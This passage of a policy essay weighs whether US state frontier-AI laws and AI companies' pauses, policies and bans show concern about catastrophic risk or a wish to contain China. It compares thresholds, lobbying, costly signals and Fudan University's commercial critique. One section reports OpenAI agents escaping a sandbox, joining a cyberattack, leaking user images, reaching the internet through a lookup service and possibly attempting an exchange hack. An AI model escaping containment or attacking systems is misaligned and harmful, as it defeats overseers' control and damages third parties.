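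Article XX of GATT does not bind AI policy. It covers trade in goods, and the US government defends its chip controls as national security measures, for which GATT has a separate exception. Readers can still check whether an AI policy that restricts foreigners also includes restrictions at home.

### Four bills from three states

The clearest American examples of even-handed measures come from state legislatures. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315.

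All four measures define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, with the threshold set at 10^26. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, traced that number to President Biden's executive order on AI. SB 1047 added a test of training cost. The three enacted laws instead reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

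| Bill | Threshold | Largest civil penalty | Reach over foreign developers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | No geographic limit in the text | Never; vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | No geographic limit in the text | 1 January 2026 |
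| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Must file with the state before developing, deploying or operating a model there | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

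SB 1047 would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to build in a shutdown mechanism before training a model. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and they would have needed an independent audit every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computation to train a covered model. This requirement could have exposed a Chinese laboratory renting American machines, but it would have applied to customers of every nationality.

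**SB 53** relies mainly on disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and send the state regular summaries about models it uses internally. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

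New York's **RAISE Act** began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats most of California's wording but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Large developers must also register with the state and name their main owners, or pay $1,000 for each day they don't.

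**SB 315** brings back the independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most notable feature Illinois added to the template.

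Published figures for the penalties differ because legislators kept reducing them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists New York's penalties as $10 million and $30 million, which was correct for the bill the legislature first passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports the cut to $1 million and $3 million, and the amended statute has the lower figures.

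In all three states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, a limit that matters for Chinese start-ups. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million must still publish a basic report about the model and disclose serious incidents. If it does neither, the attorney general cannot use the main penalty clause against it.

### Which companies are above the line

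A rule that looks neutral may bind only one country's companies, so the test has to check companies by name. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major laboratories to cross that threshold soon. The latest models from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek fell below it.

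A rule of thumb shows how far below. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses on a piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces, called tokens. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Published figures for two other Chinese models from 2025 give similar estimates of about 3.0 × 10^24 for Kimi K2, from the start-up Moonshot, and 4.8 × 10^24 for the largest open version of Alibaba's Qwen3. These estimates leave out some later training, which the laws count, but it would have had to be enormous to close the gap.

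It is less certain that DeepSeek is still below the threshold in December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the computation used for leading models grew four to five times a year. If DeepSeek's computation had grown at that rate for the two years since V3, its newest model would have used between 5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 operations, which is not far below the threshold. The 2025 finding therefore probably holds, though a single unusually large training run could exceed the threshold. Outsiders may not learn of such a run promptly, because the reports these laws require do not have to state how much computation a model used.

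| Developer | Over 10^26 operations? | Over $500 million in revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by October 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, by October 2025 | Yes, counting affiliates |
| Anthropic, Google | Very likely by now | Yes |
| Meta | Likely by now | Yes |
| Alibaba | Not with the open Qwen3 models | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not in October 2025; probably not now | Doubtful from AI sales alone |
| Moonshot | Not with Kimi K2 | Doubtful |

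DeepSeek's revenue is also hard to judge. In March 2025 the company calculated that it would earn $562,027 a day if it charged full price for all use of its models, but said it actually earned much less. Even the full amount is only about $205 million a year, well below the $500 million threshold. But the laws count the revenue of companies under common control, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls a hedge fund, so DeepSeek might exceed the threshold in a good year for the fund. Alibaba's revenue is already far above $500 million, so one sufficiently large model would bring it under the full set of duties.

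On these figures, the laws bind American developers more tightly than Chinese ones. The difference comes from scale, and the statutes don't refer to a developer's nationality.

Differences in enforcement widen the gap. The laws define deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so a Chinese company that posts a frontier model online for anyone to download has deployed it. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, points out that California's law is not limited to companies based in the state. But to hear a case, a California court would need some connection between the company and the state, and collecting a fine from a company with no American staff or assets would be harder still. Neither obstacle protects OpenAI or Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco.

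A few clauses favour the United States. Developers may redact their reports to protect American national security, but not China's. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, so a disaster caused by a lawful American military operation would not count. These clauses are good evidence that state legislators did not want to interfere with the federal government's use of AI, but they don't exempt American companies from the main duties.

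### Who lobbied for and against the bills

People who will have to obey a rule usually complain about it, so the lobbying helps show who expected the bills to bind them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI told Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that federal rules would be better than state ones, in part because they would help the United States lead on global standards. OpenAI was thus using rule-setting ambition as an argument against a safety bill. The bill's supporters included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and, more surprisingly, Musk, whose company it would have covered. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

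SB 53 had a similar line-up of supporters and opponents, but the dispute was calmer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two other industry associations would accept it only with changes. Legislators made many of the changes these three groups wanted. They dropped the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

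In New York, the bill's authors wanted stronger safeguards and technology companies wanted weaker ones, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The companies gained the most, since the final law dropped the legislature's proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final deal replaced much of the bill with California's text but kept several of New York's own provisions.

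Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for SB 315. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes the vote as a sign that Republicans were willing to join Democrats in regulating AI despite the president's warnings to the states. Both parties presented SB 315 as a law about American companies. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples of the models it covers. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the law's targets as some of "the nation's leading" AI companies.

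The industry groups that opposed these bills were mostly American, and they fought over how much the bills would burden their members. They would have had little reason to do so if the bills had mainly restrained Chinese competitors. The lobbying does not show that the burden was heavy, since companies often resist even small burdens, and some may support rules they already follow.

### Are disclosure duties too light to count?

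A Chinese critic could accept all this and reply that the laws barely restrain anyone. In its analysis, the Assembly committee calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standard for what companies disclose. A developer can write an undemanding framework and comply with it fully. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it. Under SB 1047, a model that just met the $100 million cost threshold could have brought a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

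WTO judges considered a similar objection when they asked whether China's domestic limits were real. SB 53 does impose real obligations. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its published safety promises or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Illinois will add outside audits, but the auditors will check whether a company followed its own framework and the law's other requirements, not whether its models are safe. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

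The objection is still partly right, because a light burden makes the evidence weaker. In the earlier illustration, a sponsor bent on containing China had a 0.1 chance of supporting an even-handed measure, which was assumed to shrink the American lead. A disclosure law hardly affects the lead, so the same sponsor might have a 0.3 chance of supporting it. If a sponsor moved by risk concern had a 0.4 chance, the likelihood ratio would be 0.75, and an observer who began 50% confident that the motive was containment should drop only to 43%. For a demanding bill such as SB 1047, the containment-minded sponsor's chance of support might be 0.05, which would lower the observer's confidence to 11%.

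In California, Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. He tried the more demanding SB 1047 first, so it is the better guide to his motives. Newsom vetoed that bill, objecting among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then signed the lighter SB 53, which kept a computation threshold. His signature on SB 53 is weaker evidence of his motives than Wiener's authorship of both bills is of Wiener's.

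### A model for other governments

Newsom's hope of influencing AI policy "beyond our borders" is the best-known evidence of rule-setting ambition behind SB 53. People less often repeat the rest of the sentence, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes: "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". He was at least partly thinking of other American states. In *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, the lawyers Kumayama, Levi and colleagues also expected other states to use the law as a template, and New York and Illinois have since done so.

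Much of the rivalry is therefore domestic. Newsom's law opens with the claim that California leads the world in AI, and New York's law makes the same claim for New York. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he presented his state as a "national leader in setting guardrails", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Politicians who boast like this probably want others to copy their rules, but their main audience is American voters.

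Foreign governments may copy the laws too. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" were watching California's experiment. If Beijing adopted SB 53 word for word, a Chinese company would have to publish a safety framework, but it could write the framework itself and would not need approval from an American agency or a licence for American technology. SB 53 is therefore a weak tool for controlling the Chinese industry, though a government might still value the prestige of having written the template.

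A measure that passes the even-handedness test may still reflect an ambition to set the rules, whether it comes from Sacramento or Beijing. The Chinese training-data standard that Wong and Fedasiuk criticised would also pass easily, because it binds Chinese companies first.

### Where legislators draw the line

It is easy to hide favouritism in a threshold, because a number can look technical while sorting companies by nationality. Suppose a law applied only to powerful models that anyone can download. It would not mention China, but it would heavily affect Chinese developers, who publish many of the best such models. Its sponsors could give a sincere safety reason, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. A critic would have to check how the same sponsors treated closed American models of similar power.

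The 10^26 threshold doesn't look like an attempt to target Chinese companies. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly committee named DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the bill's definition left R1 out because DeepSeek built it from V3. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that US government testing had found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack and to talk out of their safety rules than comparable American ones. A legislature looking for an excuse to restrict DeepSeek could have used that finding to lower the threshold. Instead, legislators acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and left them to future legislation.

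New York's bill came closer to covering Chinese developers. National Law Review describes a definition of frontier models that included those made by distillation. American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, but American companies also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the clause would have covered them too. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that this version of the bill applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. The amended statute omits the distillation clause, which a sponsor determined to restrain China would have had good reason to keep.

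One way to check a threshold is to see which companies a different one would cover. Lowering California's computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, would probably cover the newest Chinese models, but it would also cover smaller American ones. Lowering the revenue threshold to the $100 million in the earlier draft would affect start-ups in both countries. A change that added Chinese developers while exempting American ones of the same size would be much more suspicious.

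By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, and must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to vote publicly on any new threshold.

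## Check what the measure costs its sponsor

Anyone can say they fear an AI catastrophe, so giving something up because of that fear is more informative. Scholars of international relations call an act a "costly signal" if it reveals a motive because someone without that motive would not make the sacrifice. Statements that require no sacrifice are "cheap talk".

The size of a sacrifice is by itself a poor guide to the sponsor's motives. A company can spend heavily on safety and gain as much from the better reputation, or announce a painful pause that outsiders can't verify.

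### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could use costly signals to convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The adversaries' fear is close to the Chinese complaint. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts costs by when the sponsor incurs them and whether its later conduct changes their size.

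| Kind of cost | When the sponsor pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example between states | Equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that voters or allies would punish a leader for breaking | A published promise to pause training |
| Sunk | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops | Two weeks of lost training |
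| Instalment | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad | Computing power spent on monitoring models |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses if the state fights as it threatened | Money that a third party holds and keeps if the company breaks a limit |

Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising kinds because they work even if the public doesn't care about a broken promise. None of the company measures discussed below uses them.

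Two problems apply to companies as well as governments. First, a penalty can become trivial as a company gains power. A fine of $200 million might frighten a start-up, but a company worth a trillion dollars could pay it and carry on. Second, the people in charge can be replaced or change their minds. Even a sincere promise from today's chief executive is weak evidence of what a successor will do.

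### When a cost reveals a motive

Suppose an ambition-driven sponsor wants market share, influence over the rules or a lead over China, and a risk-concerned sponsor wants less danger. Let c be what a measure costs. Let A be what the ambition-driven sponsor would gain from it, and R what the risk-concerned sponsor would gain, including the value it places on a safer world. The measure separates the two if

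A < c < R

If c is below both A and R, either sponsor would adopt the measure, so adopting it doesn't show which kind of sponsor is behind it. If c is above both, neither sponsor would adopt it.

For example, imagine that a company pauses training at a cost of $300 million. A risk-concerned company values the pause at $500 million. An ambition-driven one would get only $100 million from it, in goodwill from customers and regulators. Only the first company would pause, so the pause reveals its motive. (These numbers are invented.)

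Now suppose the company is about to sell shares to the public, and investors pay more for companies that look responsible. Anthropic's valuation in spring 2026 was $965 billion, so an increase of just 0.05% would be worth about $480 million. Adding that to each company's gain from the pause brings the total to $580 million for the ambition-driven company and $980 million for the risk-concerned one. Both would now pay $300 million for the pause, so it no longer distinguishes between them. A pause would have to cost more than $580 million to tell them apart.

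Sometimes no sunk cost can distinguish a peaceful sponsor from an aggressive one. In one of Patell and Guest's models, a rival will attack unless it feels reassured. Suppose that the sponsor would lose 100 in a war, and that an aggressive sponsor also expects to gain 50 by exploiting its AI later. A peaceful sponsor would give up as much as 100 to reassure the rival, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 150, because it would both avoid the war and keep the expected gain. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive sponsor would therefore deter the peaceful one too.

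Similarly, an AI company that plans to cut corners would lose more under strict regulation than a careful company would, so it may be willing to spend more on looking safe enough to avoid it.

Tying hands can also help by making even the aggressive sponsor keep the promise, as it would if breaking it carried a penalty of more than 50. The rival still wouldn't know which kind of sponsor it faced, but it would be safer. A Chinese official might reasonably prefer an American promise backed by a large penalty over any amount of evidence that the Americans are sincere.

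Nobody knows A or R exactly, so an observer has to ask whether a company that didn't care about the danger would have found the measure worthwhile anyway. That requires knowing what the measure cost, who confirmed the cost, and whether the company could easily reverse the measure.

### Limits that AI companies set themselves

| Measure | Cost to the company | Who confirmed the cost | Could the company reverse it? |
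|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | None unless it had to pause or broke its word | There was no pause to confirm | Yes, and it did in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Lost or delayed sales of unknown value | Nobody outside the company | Yes |
| Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms, February 2026 | Government business, and billions of dollars in revenue by its own estimate | The government's retaliation was public, but the estimate was Anthropic's | Only if the government agreed |
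| OpenAI's training pauses, summer and September 2026 | About two weeks of some training, then 11 days of its most advanced work | OpenAI only | Yes, and both ended |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits, November 2026 | None yet | There is nothing to confirm | No limit exists yet |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with levels of protection. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the protections the company had ready. It was trying to bind itself, since breaking the promise would embarrass it in front of customers, employees and regulators.

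But Anthropic could rewrite the policy. In May 2025, shortly before its strictest protections so far took effect, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders. In February 2026 it dropped the central promise and committed to delaying development only in narrower circumstances, chiefly if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone.

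A company concerned about risk could sincerely reach that conclusion, but a company driven by ambition would also find it convenient, so the change is only weak evidence about motive. It is better evidence that the promise had never constrained Anthropic much. Three months after dropping the promise, the company raised $65 billion, so investors evidently did not punish it much.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that the policy led Anthropic to build expensive safety testing and compliance reviews into its research. Those running costs are better evidence of commitment than a promise to pause, which the company could delete.

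**The limited release of Mythos Preview.** In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It withheld the model from the public because of the danger that such capabilities would spread. According to Fudan University, about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Apple, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. By 2 June the programme had grown to about 150 organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

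Anthropic presumably lost some sales, but it never had to show how many. It also gained publicity and closer ties with very large customers, which a company with no interest in safety would have wanted too. The sacrifice was fairly short, because on 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But even a two-month delay could matter if defenders used it to fix the flaws.

Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms is stronger evidence. In 2025 the company won a US Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million, one of several such awards to AI companies. It kept restrictions that barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When the contract came up for renewal, the department asked Anthropic to remove the restrictions, and Anthropic refused.

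On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation the government had previously reserved for foreign competitors. Anthropic sued and said the restriction would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. On 1 May the Defense Department announced agreements with eight other technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks.

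The billions are Anthropic's own figure, from a lawsuit in which it had reason to make the damage sound large. But an opponent imposed the penalty publicly, so we don't have to take Anthropic's word that there was one. To judge motive, we need to know what the company expected to lose when it made its choice, because an unexpected loss wouldn't show what it was willing to give up. Hegseth had threatened the designation before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knew roughly what it was risking.

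Fudan's analysts call the restrictions part of a carefully built image of corporate responsibility. That image probably had commercial value, but refusing the contract terms was a risky way to build it. A company driven by ambition could have accepted the terms, kept the contract and promoted its safety research elsewhere. The refusal also fits poorly with the aim of containing China, since a company that mainly wanted American superiority would hardly limit the American military.

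It is less clear whether the refusal shows concern about catastrophic risk. Steven Murdoch, a professor at University College London whom the analysts cite, thinks that Anthropic defines AI safety narrowly and is flexible about national security work. The analysts add that the two restrictions mainly protect Americans. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic gave up a lot for a principle that was mostly about how a government should use AI, and someone could hold that principle firmly without worrying much about AI killing millions of people.

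### OpenAI stops training, twice

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

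OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, but estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is an instalment cost, meaning one that OpenAI must keep bearing for as long as the monitoring continues. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that staff must also halt a training run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so false alarms will take up time as well.

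Despite the new controls, on 20 September another agent that was supposed to have no internet access discovered it could send queries to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company had again stopped training its most advanced models. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

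On 16 September, just before the second pause, Qi published Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would actually slow down. Taken literally, the prediction was wrong within four days. It was already doubtful when Ma made it, because OpenAI had announced its first pause a month earlier.

The pauses are weaker evidence against Ma's broader point that companies want only their competitors to slow down. OpenAI paused because its containment had failed. Its agents had attacked other organisations' computers, including some government websites, and leaked private images from ChatGPT users. A company that cared only about money might also pause, to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. The net cost of a pause is what the company loses by stopping minus the damage it avoids, and the avoided damage is large after a containment failure.

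Suppose a risk-concerned company would pause after such a failure 90% of the time, and an ambition-driven one 70% of the time. An observer who began 50% confident that ambition was the main motive should drop only to 44% after seeing the pause. Without any incident, the chances of pausing might be 30% and 5%. A pause would then be unlikely from either company but six times as likely from the risk-concerned one, so the observer's confidence in ambition should drop from 50% to 14%.

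The steps OpenAI took beyond repairing the leak are more revealing. It kept its largest run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended, and it required stronger evidence of this throughout training. A company driven by ambition had less reason to do either. The delays were limited, though. By 1 September, OpenAI was describing in *Path to Astra* the safeguards for releasing Astra, the model whose hacking ability had helped prompt the first slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that although both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases or work, "neither is stopping."

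The pauses are much better evidence against a wish to hold China back than for concern about catastrophic risk. Stopping the sponsor's best models for 11 days did nothing to slow Chinese laboratories and gave them that much time to catch up. Concern about risk could explain the pauses, but so could fear of lawsuits.

Outsiders have confirmed more about the failures than about the pauses. The research organisation Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. No outside body has published a similar check of which training runs stopped or for how long. OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments* only on 16 November, when it invited Transluce and three other organisations to examine its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

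Outside access does not entirely solve the problem. The evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and was free to state its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Redacting it would be equally sensible for a company worried about a dangerous race or one protecting its trade secrets.

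### A limit without a number

Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control over the future.

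That would be an enormous sacrifice, but OpenAI has not yet had to make any of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, a company can support the limit whether or not it expects to obey it.

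Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The argument is reasonable, but supporting shared rules is weaker evidence of genuine concern than pausing alone, because a company may lose no ground if its competitors stop too.

The choice of measurement could give one company an advantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts each token, or piece of text, on average. Lower scores are better. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) warns that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does.

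Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each accumulating 1,000 units of surprise. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their averages per token are 1.0 and about 0.77. A limit at 0.8 would stop the second company but not the first. On these facts, a careless limit would bind Anthropic before OpenAI. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would easily correct this, and Pachocki's proposal also allowed for other measurements. OpenAI's response to such a correction would be a small but useful test of its motives.

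Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's scores over time and offered to work on shared measures for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Companies rarely share such data, so both gave up a little secrecy by publishing it. Kaplan also objected that the score ignores reinforcement learning, which makes models much better at tasks such as writing code. A limit on perplexity alone would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

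Kaplan's objection is technically sound, but a company trying to delay a limit that might bind it first would say the same thing. If Anthropic proposed a broader measure and then accepted a limit that stopped one of its own models, that would be evidence that the objection was not a delaying tactic.

### The commercial reading from Fudan

Two Fudan University analyses, published on 15 and 17 June 2026, make the most detailed Chinese case that Anthropic's safety policy serves its business. They deserve attention partly because they describe how the company would profit, so the accusation can be tested.

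The first mechanism is the share sale. Anthropic had filed for it three days before calling for a coordinated pause. The analysts argue that investors can put a price on a reputation for safety. Warnings about powerful AI also advertise the company that builds it. In the report that contained the call, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its own software. A reader could take this as a sign of approaching danger or as a reason to buy the shares.

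The second mechanism is compliance costs. On 11 June, Amodei proposed compulsory testing by outside experts for models above a threshold of computing power, and government authority to block dangerous ones. Fudan University argues that Anthropic already does much of this testing, so the rule would cost it little while burdening start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, and it can be a form of regulatory capture. A company may welcome a rule that costs it money, as long as its competitors lose more.

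The analysts are right that Anthropic gave up little by calling for a pause in June. Its offer applied only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped, so Anthropic did not contradict it by releasing Fable 5 five days later.

Their argument about the share sale is weaker when applied to Anthropic's whole record. The company published its scaling policy almost three years before the filing and accepted the Pentagon's penalties about three months before it. If investors valued a reputation for safety so highly, it was an odd time to drop the promise to pause. A defender of the commercial reading can reply that freedom to keep training was worth even more. But then the commercial reading explains both strengthening and weakening a safety policy, so neither is strong evidence for it.

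Anthropic's behavior after it sold shares to the public in November 2026 will be more informative. The extra reward in the numerical example should shrink after the sale, so if the company was spending on safety mostly to impress investors, that spending should fall as a share of its research over the next few years. A public sale also makes some false claims riskier, because American investors can sue a company over misleading statements in its offering documents.

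The argument that compliance costs favor large companies depends on which companies a law covers. If an audit costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, 2% for one earning $500 million, and 10% for one earning $100 million. A large company that wanted to crush small competitors would therefore want the audit requirement to cover them. In his essay, Amodei takes credit for helping to pass the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but their $500 million revenue threshold would exempt a start-up earning $100 million even from the audit Illinois requires.

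Amodei's June proposal is more open to the charge because, as Fudan describes it, the threshold depends only on computing power. If the threshold were near the 10^26 operations in the state laws, almost no university could afford to cross it. But a Chinese company with modest revenue and a very large model might cross it, and so might an American start-up with rich investors. To find out whether Anthropic wants to burden such companies, an observer could ask whether it would support a revenue exemption or public money for their tests.

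The proposal would also put Anthropic at risk, which the analysts partly acknowledge. Giving officials the power to block models can be very expensive for a company that sells them, as Anthropic learned the next day when the government restricted two of its models.

### A ban that cost money without revealing why

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. It had already barred customers in China, but a Chinese company could still sign up through a subsidiary in a place like Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

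The figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company could reverse the ban by editing its terms of service. But if the estimate is right, a business that cared only about this year's sales would not have imposed the ban, so the ban shows that Anthropic was committed to something besides those sales.

Anthropic said it imposed the ban because Chinese law could force these customers to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and because they might use Claude to help the Chinese military or to improve competing models through distillation. Someone worried about catastrophic risk could accept the ban's cost to keep dangerous capabilities away from developers they considered careless. Someone else could accept it to contain China by slowing its AI industry, or to gain a commercial advantage by stopping rivals from copying the product. If the ban cost $200 million and was worth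 $300 million to each of these three people, all of them would have imposed it.

The separating condition compares only two motives at a time. The Pentagon dispute and the ban both cost Anthropic money. The dispute is evidence against containment as the motive because it restricted the American military, but a supporter of containment would want the ban. If the ban had cost twice as much, that would show that Anthropic's motive was stronger, but not which of the three motives it was.

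The breadth of the ban is more informative than its cost. The ban applies to customers based on who owns them, regardless of how they use Claude. A Chinese-owned carmaker that used Claude to translate brochures in Singapore lost access, as did a laboratory training a competing AI.

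## Check whether the restriction fits the danger it names

A restriction fits the danger it names if it reaches the people who could cause that danger and leaves most others alone. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers fits only loosely. Government restrictions deserve the same check, because a sponsor who wants to prevent a disaster and one who wants to slow a rival would usually draw a rule's boundaries in different places. Four questions help:

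1. What danger does the sponsor name? Helping terrorists make a pathogen is a catastrophic risk. China overtaking the United States is not, however much Americans may dislike the prospect.
2. Do the measure's targets match the sources of that danger?
3. Would it apply to an equally dangerous developer at home or in an allied country?
4. Could a Chinese developer escape it by meeting a safety standard?

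The last two questions can mislead. Export controls don't apply to American developers that buy their chips at home, so it is fairer to ask whether the same sponsor supports another rule that covers them. Developers in allied countries are a better comparison, because Washington could restrict exports to them just as easily. A safety exit needs a standard that officials can check, and they may not have one.

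### Chip controls since October 2022

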